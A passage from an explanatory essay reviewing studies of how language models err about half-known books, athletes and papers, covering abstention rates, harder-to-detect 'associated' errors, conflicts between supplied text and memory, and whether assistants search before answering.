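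| Athletes | Declined all five times | Fully correct, strict | Remaining | Remaining as share of all 42 | Remaining as share of those not declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 7 | 7 | 28 | 67% | 80% |
| Obscure | 28 | not graded | up to 14 | up to 33% | up to 100% |
| Invented | 24 | 0 | 18 | 43% | 100% |

Famous athletes have the highest error rate per question and the lowest per answer. Given how errors are counted, a partly memorized book could show the same pattern. The comparison is relevant because these athletes are famous in Poland, and Gemma seems to know many of them only slightly. Under the strict rule, Gemma was fully correct about 7 athletes, compared with 19 for Bielik 11B.

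The ranking per question is uncertain, however. Gemma's answers were graded only under the strict rule. Under the lenient rule, the number of athletes described fully correctly rose by 14 for each of the three larger Bielik models. If Gemma's number rose as much, 14 famous athletes would remain, no more than the maximum for obscure ones and fewer than the 18 invented ones. The remaining group may also include famous athletes whom Gemma sometimes declined to describe and otherwise described correctly. Brzezinka identified Gemma's refusals by searching for certain phrases, a method that had missed both genuine refusals in Bielik's answers.

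The result doesn't hold for the whole Gemma family either. The smaller Gemma-4-E4B never declined all five times for any athlete, and it was fully correct about only three famous ones. Like Bielik, it made the most errors about invented athletes, however the errors are counted.

### Obscure or invented

Models don't always treat obscure and invented subjects alike, and a novel that a model has never seen could resemble either. Gemma-4-12B declined to answer slightly more often for obscure athletes than for invented ones. *HalluHard* (2026), which tested more powerful models including GPT-5.2, found the opposite with artworks and research papers.

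The researchers used the same question templates for real and invented works. The real works were papers with fewer than 50 citations and pieces by lesser-known artists in local galleries. One question asked for the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a real work by Abir Karmakar, and another asked which gallery represents *Fragments of the Lost Meridian*, which does not exist. Models tended to give wrong answers about the obscure real works and were more likely to abstain on the invented ones.

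*HalluHard* suggests that an obscure work leaves some trace in the training data, while an invented one leaves nothing consistent, and that this trace puts the model in a "dangerous middle zone" where a guess has some chance of being right. This closely resembles the suspicion about half-known books, but it remains a hypothesis. The researchers did not measure how much the models had stored about each work, and the test had no famous works for comparison. The invented titles might also have looked artificial. In the Bielik study, researchers could partly separate obscure names from invented ones using the model's internal activity (AUROC 0.70 to 0.82), but Brzezinka attributes some of that separation to the strings themselves.

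Reasoning before answering made GPT-5.2 abstain much more, especially on obscure works, but made DeepSeek's models abstain less. A model's training and settings can therefore affect how it responds to questions about a barely known subject.

Error rates also differ greatly between models on invented subjects. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested six models on invented concepts and found error rates ranging from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. Models that abstained more on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones, so a low error rate on invented ones may partly reflect a general reluctance to answer. The models had an error rate of 33.4% when asked what a concept meant, but 16.2% when asked whether it existed. A reader unsure about an obscure novel could therefore ask whether the book exists before asking about its plot.

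### Fewer errors, but harder to detect

A model that has to answer every question usually makes fewer errors about popular subjects. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that the kind of error also changes with popularity. They had Llama 3 8B complete 12,293 factual sentences, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", and sorted its wrong answers into two kinds.

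The researchers sorted the errors by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the sentence and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. They called an error "associated" if the predictions changed more than the average for right answers, meaning that the error depended heavily on what the model had stored about the subject. One example is giving Chicago as Obama's birthplace, since many texts link him with the city. They called the other errors "unassociated", such as naming a plausible city for a person the model has no information about.

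| Subject's popularity | Right | Associated error | Unassociated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

The total error rate fell from 95% for the least popular subjects to 48% for the most popular. But associated errors rose from 1% to 14% of all questions, and from about 1% to 29% of all errors.

Associated errors were much harder to detect than unassociated ones. Methods that use the model's internal states or confidence separated unassociated errors from right answers with AUROCs of about 0.86 to 0.93. For associated errors, the range was 0.48 to 0.69, which is close to chance at the lower end. Cheang and colleagues also tried to train the model to refuse questions that had led to each kind of error while still answering the ones it got right. The model then refused 82% of the questions that had led to unassociated errors, but only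 33% of those that had led to associated errors.

This is some of the best evidence that partial knowledge makes errors harder to catch, although it concerns automatic detectors, not human readers. The cutoff between the two kinds of error is somewhat arbitrary, and some of the similarity is inevitable because the errors were sorted by their resemblance to right answers. But the researchers found the same similarity in internal measurements they had not used for the sorting. Wrongly saying that the captain of the *Samuel Enderby* lost a leg, as Ahab did, would probably be an associated error.

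Popularity helps some models and tasks more than others. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, questions about scientists produced fewer errors in all eight model settings when at least one candidate was among the most famous 1%. For one GPT setting, the error rate was 5.1% with such a candidate and 10.9% without. But *Beyond Questions* (2026) found almost no effect for Llama 4 Scout, with between 51% and 54% of the model's statements correct at all three levels of popularity.

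### From invented papers to exact citations

Citation counts give a finer measure of a paper's familiarity, since a frequently cited paper probably appears often in the training data. Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, asked GPT-4.1 to recommend five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics, then checked all 100 records by hand. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 described a real paper but got at least one detail wrong, and 17 described papers that do not exist.

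For the real papers, Niimi scored how closely each record matched the true one, with 1 as a perfect match. The scores rose with the logarithm of the citation count (correlation 0.75). Above roughly 1,000 citations, many records were nearly verbatim. An extended version of the study, *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2026), places the start of this range at 1,248 citations and the point where recall begins to replace invention at about 90.

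These thresholds are only rough guides. The original paper on retrieval-augmented generation, which gives models documents to consult, had 12,218 citations, but GPT-4.1 still gave it the wrong journal, year, volume and pages, and its record scored 0.816.

The extended study also examined which details GPT-4.1 got right in the 68 partly correct records:

- Titles and first authors became more accurate as citations increased, starting from fairly low counts.
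- Co-authors and journal names were almost always wrong for less-cited papers and began to improve only at about 1,000 citations.
- Volume and page numbers remained unreliable even for highly cited papers.
- The accuracy of the year had no clear relationship with citations.

Niimi's explanation is that web pages often mention a paper's title and first author, while its volume and page numbers rarely appear outside reference lists. Texts about a novel also mention some details more often than others.

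The prompt may partly explain the result for years. It asked for recent papers and included a sample record dated 2023. The extended study compares four wrong records with the true ones, and the model gave 2023 in all four, though the actual papers date from 2020 to 2022. Niimi instead suggests that the model guesses a year from when research on the topic was most active.

The prompt also required the model to answer in a fixed data format without explanation. Niimi says this effectively prevented it from answering "I don't know", although it could leave individual fields blank. GPT-4.1 chose which papers to recommend, so the sample leaves out papers it had not memorized even in part. The studies therefore can't show whether a model declines to answer less often as a paper becomes more familiar.

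Accuracy rose with exposure, with no sign that moderately cited papers produced more errors than rarely cited ones. But partial memory can look like a record with the right title and first author and the wrong journal and pages. Such a record can pass a quick check because the paper exists, while a search for a completely invented paper finds nothing.

### What is known about books

When models can decline to answer, a subject's popularity affects both how often they answer and how often those answers are right. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) asked models 5,000 questions drawn from Wikipedia pages of varying prominence. Llama 3.1 405B declined 57% of the questions, and 27% of its answers were wrong. It declined more often on obscure pages, but its error rate per answer stayed roughly constant, so it must have made more errors per question asked about prominent pages. GPT-4o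 declined only 4% of the questions, and its answers were wrong more often for obscure pages than for prominent ones.

As part of the *Head-to-Tail* test, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked models 3,000 questions about books listed on Goodreads and told them to reply "unsure" when they lacked confidence. They divided the books into three groups by popularity, with only 2.3% of the titles in the most popular group.

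| Model | Books | Right | Wrong | Unsure | Errors per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Most popular | 22.8% | 24.4% | 52.8% | 52% |
| GPT-4 | Middle | 24.3% | 21.8% | 53.9% | 47% |
| GPT-4 | Least popular | 16.9% | 12.0% | 71.1% | 42% |
| Llama 2 70B | Most popular | 15.0% | 52.2% | 32.8% | 78% |
| Llama 2 70B | Middle | 12.9% | 54.4% | 32.7% | 81% |
| Llama 2 70B | Least popular | 3.1% | 56.9% | 40.0% | 95% |

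GPT-4 made twice as many errors per question about the most popular books as about the least popular. It also made more errors per answer about the popular books, although across all subjects in the test its errors per answer rose from 37% for the most popular group to 46% for the least popular. Llama 2 made more errors about obscure books, both per question and per answer. Sun and colleagues suspect that models differ in how well they detect gaps in their knowledge.

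The GPT-4 figures are the closest available support for the suspicion about familiar books, but they have two serious limits. The questions covered facts about a book, such as its author, and not what happens in it, and popularity is only a stand-in for memorization. One wrong answer shows how one book's obscurity and another's fame can combine to cause an error. When asked who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996, GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a much better-known novel with that title, instead of Stuart Woods.

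Small changes to the prompt also affected how often ChatGPT answered rather than abstained. Its error rate rose by 13 percentage points without the "unsure" option. When the researchers replaced an example in the prompt with one that closely resembled the question, ChatGPT's right answers about popular subjects rose by 8.9 points and its wrong answers by 7.5. A model may therefore be more likely to answer when the kind of question is familiar, not just when the subject is.

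No published study appears to vary how much of each book a model has memorized while recording its errors, abstentions and confidence. Llama 3.1 70B would be a good candidate because Cooper and colleagues have already measured how much of 200 books it can reproduce. The version trained to follow instructions also declines questions and makes errors often enough to compare books. When Bang and colleagues tested it, it declined 52% of their questions and was wrong in 37% of its answers.

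## Does giving the model the text remove the errors?

Giving the model the text helps but doesn't remove every error. A model with the book in its prompt can copy details from it instead of relying on memory, so it can name the surgeon aboard the *Samuel Enderby* even if it learned nothing about him in training. A reader can paste in a chapter or the whole novel, or use an assistant that searches for passages. But even with the novels supplied, GPT-4 correctly answered fewer than half of the short-answer questions in NovelQA. A model can miss the relevant passage, or it can answer from memory where the text differs or leaves something out.

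### Missing the relevant passage

A model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to search novels, using book collections in which 90% of the books were longer than 51,000 tokens and the longest had 2.5 million. Their model could hold only 16,000 to 20,000 tokens, so it had to search each book in steps and keep notes. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 can take in about a million tokens, which is enough for almost any novel.

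A model may still overlook something in a text that fits in its context window. Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025), of the AI search company Chroma, note that models often do equally well at every text length on the usual tests, but these tests are too narrow to represent ordinary use. Many of them plant one fact in a long text and ask the model to find it. *Not All Needles Are Found* (Ebrahimzadeh and Salili, 2026) extends this kind of test because a model's reliability also depends on how the facts are distributed through the text.

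Questions about literature are harder because the right passage may share few words with the question. In *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models*, Thai and Iyyer (2025) gave models the full text of a classic and an excerpt of published criticism with one quotation removed, then asked them to supply the quotation. The researchers used 292 excerpts about seven books and tried to filter out quotations so common that a model could give them from memory.

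On 40 of the excerpts, Gemini 2.5 Pro found the right quotation 62.5% of the time. One of the researchers, who has a literature degree and had read the novels, found 55% using a searchable copy. Weaker models did far worse, and Llama 3.3 70B found 2.1% of the quotations in the full set.

Many of the wrong answers were probably real passages from the book. For a critic's remark about Chillingworth, the villain of *The Scarlet Letter*, three leading models chose a description of his uneven shoulders, but the critic had quoted a description of horror crossing his face. Some choices that counted as wrong were also reasonable. For one excerpt about *Frankenstein*, Gemini and the human expert picked the same incorrect sentence.

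### Summaries from memory and from the text

To summarize a book, a model has to use all of it. Fu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize 25 classics, each writing five summaries of every book from memory and five from the full text. For each model, they compared every summary from memory with every summary from the text, for a total of 25 comparisons per book. A judge model gave 1 point if the summary from memory was more complete, −1 if the summary from the text was, and 0 for a tie. A book's score is the sum of these points, so if the judge preferred memory 22 times and the text three times, the score would be 19.

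The average score was negative for every combination of writer and judge, and many books scored below −20, so having the text usually led to a more complete summary. Four books were exceptions in at least some settings:

- *The Divine Comedy* and *Hamlet* scored between 19 and 25 when Gemini wrote the summaries, but between −3 and −25 when GPT-4.1 did.
- *Ulysses* scored above zero in most settings.
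- *The Count of Monte Cristo* scored above 20 for some combinations of writer and judge.

Fu and colleagues suggest that models lose track of the middle of a very long book such as *The Count of Monte Cristo*, which has nearly half a million words. Length can't explain the result for *Hamlet*, which is short. For *The Divine Comedy*, some of Gemini's summaries were incomplete, although the model had not reached its output limit. The researchers suspect that Gemini tried to go through the poem's many cantos one by one. In that case, Gemini did better from memory because it handled the text poorly, not because it remembered the poem especially well.

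The judges also had no copy of the book, and the prompt asked them only about completeness. If a model writing from memory invented a scene in *Ulysses*, the judge could count it as something the other summary had missed. The researchers read some summaries of the four unusual books and mostly agreed with the judges, but they don't report how many false details they found. The prompt always put the summary from memory first, so any preference the judges had for the first or second summary would have affected the scores.

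*BookWorm* (2024) also compared memory with retrieved passages, by having models write about fictional characters. For in-depth analyses, models given no text scored higher on every measure than models given passages that a search program had selected from the book. The researchers took this as a sign that the models had seen the texts in training. For shorter descriptions, models without the text were competitive but did not do best. Selected passages can leave out much of what a character does, while a model may have memorized whole study guides.

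### When the text contradicts memory

If a reader supplies a faithful copy of a novel and the model's memory conflicts with it, the memory is usually wrong. The text and the memory can also conflict because the reader has an abridged edition, an unusual translation or a retelling. In both cases, the reader wants the model to follow the text.

Current models nearly always follow the text they are given when it is short and clear. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 factual questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Before each question, the model read one sentence that stated a false answer as fact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. Llama 4 Maverick was less consistent, giving the false answer for 94.7% of the least popular subjects and 72.0% of the most popular.

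The models followed the sentence less often if they had answered from memory earlier in the conversation. The rate fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5. All five models also followed it less often when the subject was more popular. Llama followed it 84.6% of the time for the least popular third of subjects and 53.8% of the time for the most popular third.

Keeping the original answer was often right in this test, because the added sentences were false. But if a reader asks which limb the captain of the *Samuel Enderby* lost, is wrongly told "a leg", and then pastes in the chapter, the model might stick to its first answer, particularly because *Moby-Dick* is so famous. Starting a new conversation with the chapter avoids this problem.

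The wording of the instructions matters too. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to answer only from the document, they did so almost every time, but when told to use their own knowledge, they did so between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model.

Longer texts are a harder test. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 questions about the introduction to each of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo program. They then made ten altered versions of each article, replacing all the names, dates and other numbers while keeping the structure and logic. A model that relied only on the text it was given should do equally well on the original and altered versions.

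All nine models did worse on the altered articles, by 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, so its error rate rose by more than three-quarters. But on questions that required reasoning, only about 1% to 3% of the models' errors on altered articles matched the original article's answer. Familiarity with a text therefore seems to help a model in some way other than supplying the answer. A model may likewise read a half-remembered novel more accurately than an unknown one.

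The models whose results Tighidet and colleagues plot did worst on partly altered articles. Their accuracy fell as the share of replaced names and numbers rose toward half, then partly recovered as the rest were replaced. A retelling of a classic that keeps the main characters but changes some events resembles these articles, so it could cause more errors than a completely unfamiliar story.

### Altered novels

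Researchers have used similar changes to keep memorized answers out of reading tests. *∞Bench* (2024) replaces the names of main characters and other important names to create "fake novels". *XL²Bench* (2024) translates novels between English and Chinese and replaces names, places and times throughout the text and the questions. *Beyond Math* (2024) describes replacing all the character names in stories with names from a different culture. In a related test, three models did noticeably worse when they could not fully rely on memorization.

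A famous plot is still recognizable after the names are changed. If Ahab became "Captain Stone", a model could still recognize *Moby-Dick* from the white whale and the missing leg. The name-swapping test with *Persuasion* also gave the model the book's title, and the model sometimes answered with the original name.

A more informative test would change a detail of the plot. Researchers could rewrite the chapter about the *Samuel Enderby* so that its captain lost an eye instead of an arm, then give the model the altered chapter and ask what he lost. The answer "an eye" would show that the model had followed the text, "an arm" would show that it had used an accurate memory of the novel, and "a leg" would suggest that it had confused the captain with Ahab. Repeating the test with novels that the model has memorized to different degrees would show whether partial memorization makes this confusion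 between characters more common.

### When the text leaves something out

The first British edition of *Moby-Dick* lacked the epilogue, in which Ishmael explains that he survived by floating on a coffin. If a reader supplies that edition and asks how Ishmael survived, the model should reply that the text doesn't explain it, but a model that has memorized the epilogue may mention the coffin anyway.

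*When the Text Is Silent*, a November 2026 study, tested this kind of gap-filling with people's names. The researchers chose 995 people from the most-viewed English Wikipedia pages of the previous year and, for each, wrote short texts about an ordinary person with the same name. They used the same texts with invented names as a control. Three models had to record the person's occupation, age group, country and gender using only the text, or reply that they could not tell.

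When a text contradicted memorized facts, for example by describing a famous person's namesake as a plumber in Winnipeg, none of the models gave the memorized fact under the standard instructions. When the text left the facts out, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always replied that they could not tell the person's occupation, age or country. GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the famous person's occupation 17.0% of the time, age group 14.9% of the time and country 6.8% of the time. For example, it recorded Sheryl Crow's occupation as entertainment when the text mentioned only that she liked long walks and had a vegetable garden. It never filled in these details for the invented names.

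Of the 359 details that GPT-5.6 Luna added about the famous names, 354 were true of the famous person, so checking them against an encyclopedia would not reveal that the text didn't support them. These people were among the most-read-about in the world, so details added to a partly memorized novel would probably be wrong more often. The model also added occupations more often for people with sustained public attention (30.7%) than for those whose page views peaked in a single month (7.3%). If books follow the same pattern, a model will add unsupported details most often for the classics it has memorized best.

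Pressure to be accurate made the problem worse. When the prompt warned that annotators with low accuracy would lose their place in the project, GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the occupation 25.7% of the time. When the prompt promised a bonus for specific answers, the rate was 29.3%. Reminding the model that the person might only share a famous person's name reduced the rate to zero, and so did replacing the name with a placeholder. However, the reminder also lowered the model's accuracy on gender from 85.9% to 77.7% in cases where the text stated the gender.

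### Do models look up familiar works?

An assistant with a search tool may answer from memory when it should check, because the title is familiar. *It's Not a Lie If You Believe It* (shubhamg, 2026), a small study of Claude models on a personal blog, is the most relevant test. It is about an episode of the sitcom *Seinfeld* in which Jerry takes a lie-detector test after denying that he watches the soap opera *Melrose Place*. His friend George, the show's habitual liar, only gives him advice. When shubhamg correctly recalled that the story was about Jerry, Claude Opus 4.8 replied that it was about George, invented a girlfriend for him and attributed George's most famous line to Jerry.

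shubhamg offered each model a web-search tool 48 times and recorded whether it searched before starting to answer.

| Model | Searched first | Answered from memory | Wrong from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 33 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 13 | 35 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 | 45 | 18 |

Sonnet searched every time. Without the search tool, it named the wrong character in all 36 attempts at a direct question about who took the test. Opus 4.8 rarely searched, and 40% of its answers from memory were wrong. It had answered the direct question correctly in 179 of 180 attempts, so the fact was in its memory, but it often gave the story about George when asked another way.

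Settings also affected how often models searched. Opus 5 searched 8% of the time at low effort and every time when it had more time to reason. But when shubhamg added the standard instructions from Anthropic's chat app, Opus 5 searched only 17% of the time, even at high effort.

This is weak evidence about novels, because the test covered one episode and one company's models, and other Claude models did most of the grading. The search tool returned no results, so the test shows only whether a model tried to check. Still, it gives readers good reason to ask explicitly for a search, even when the work is famous and the assistant sounds sure.

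### Checking an answer against the book

The most useful check is to find the relevant passage, give it to the model in a new conversation, and instruct it to answer only from that passage and say so if the answer isn't there. The model is also less likely to miss something in a short passage. If the reader doesn't know where the passage is, the model can suggest a chapter or a phrase to search for, and the reader can confirm that the chapter or phrase exists.

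The reader can also ask the model for the exact sentence that supports its answer and search for it in the book. This is better than asking the same question again, since a model can repeat a false detail. A failed search doesn't prove the answer is wrong, since the model may have reworded a genuine passage. Thai and Iyyer used approximate matching to allow for small typographical differences. But approximate matching could also accept a quotation that changes "arm" to "leg", so the reader should compare the words the answer depends on.

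Confirming that a quotation appears in the text doesn't show who said it or what it proves. In the *Seinfeld* study, models attributed George's line to Jerry, Kramer, Elaine and once to Jerry's mother. Searching only for the wording would have turned up a genuine line every time, so it helps to read enough of the surrounding text to see who is speaking.
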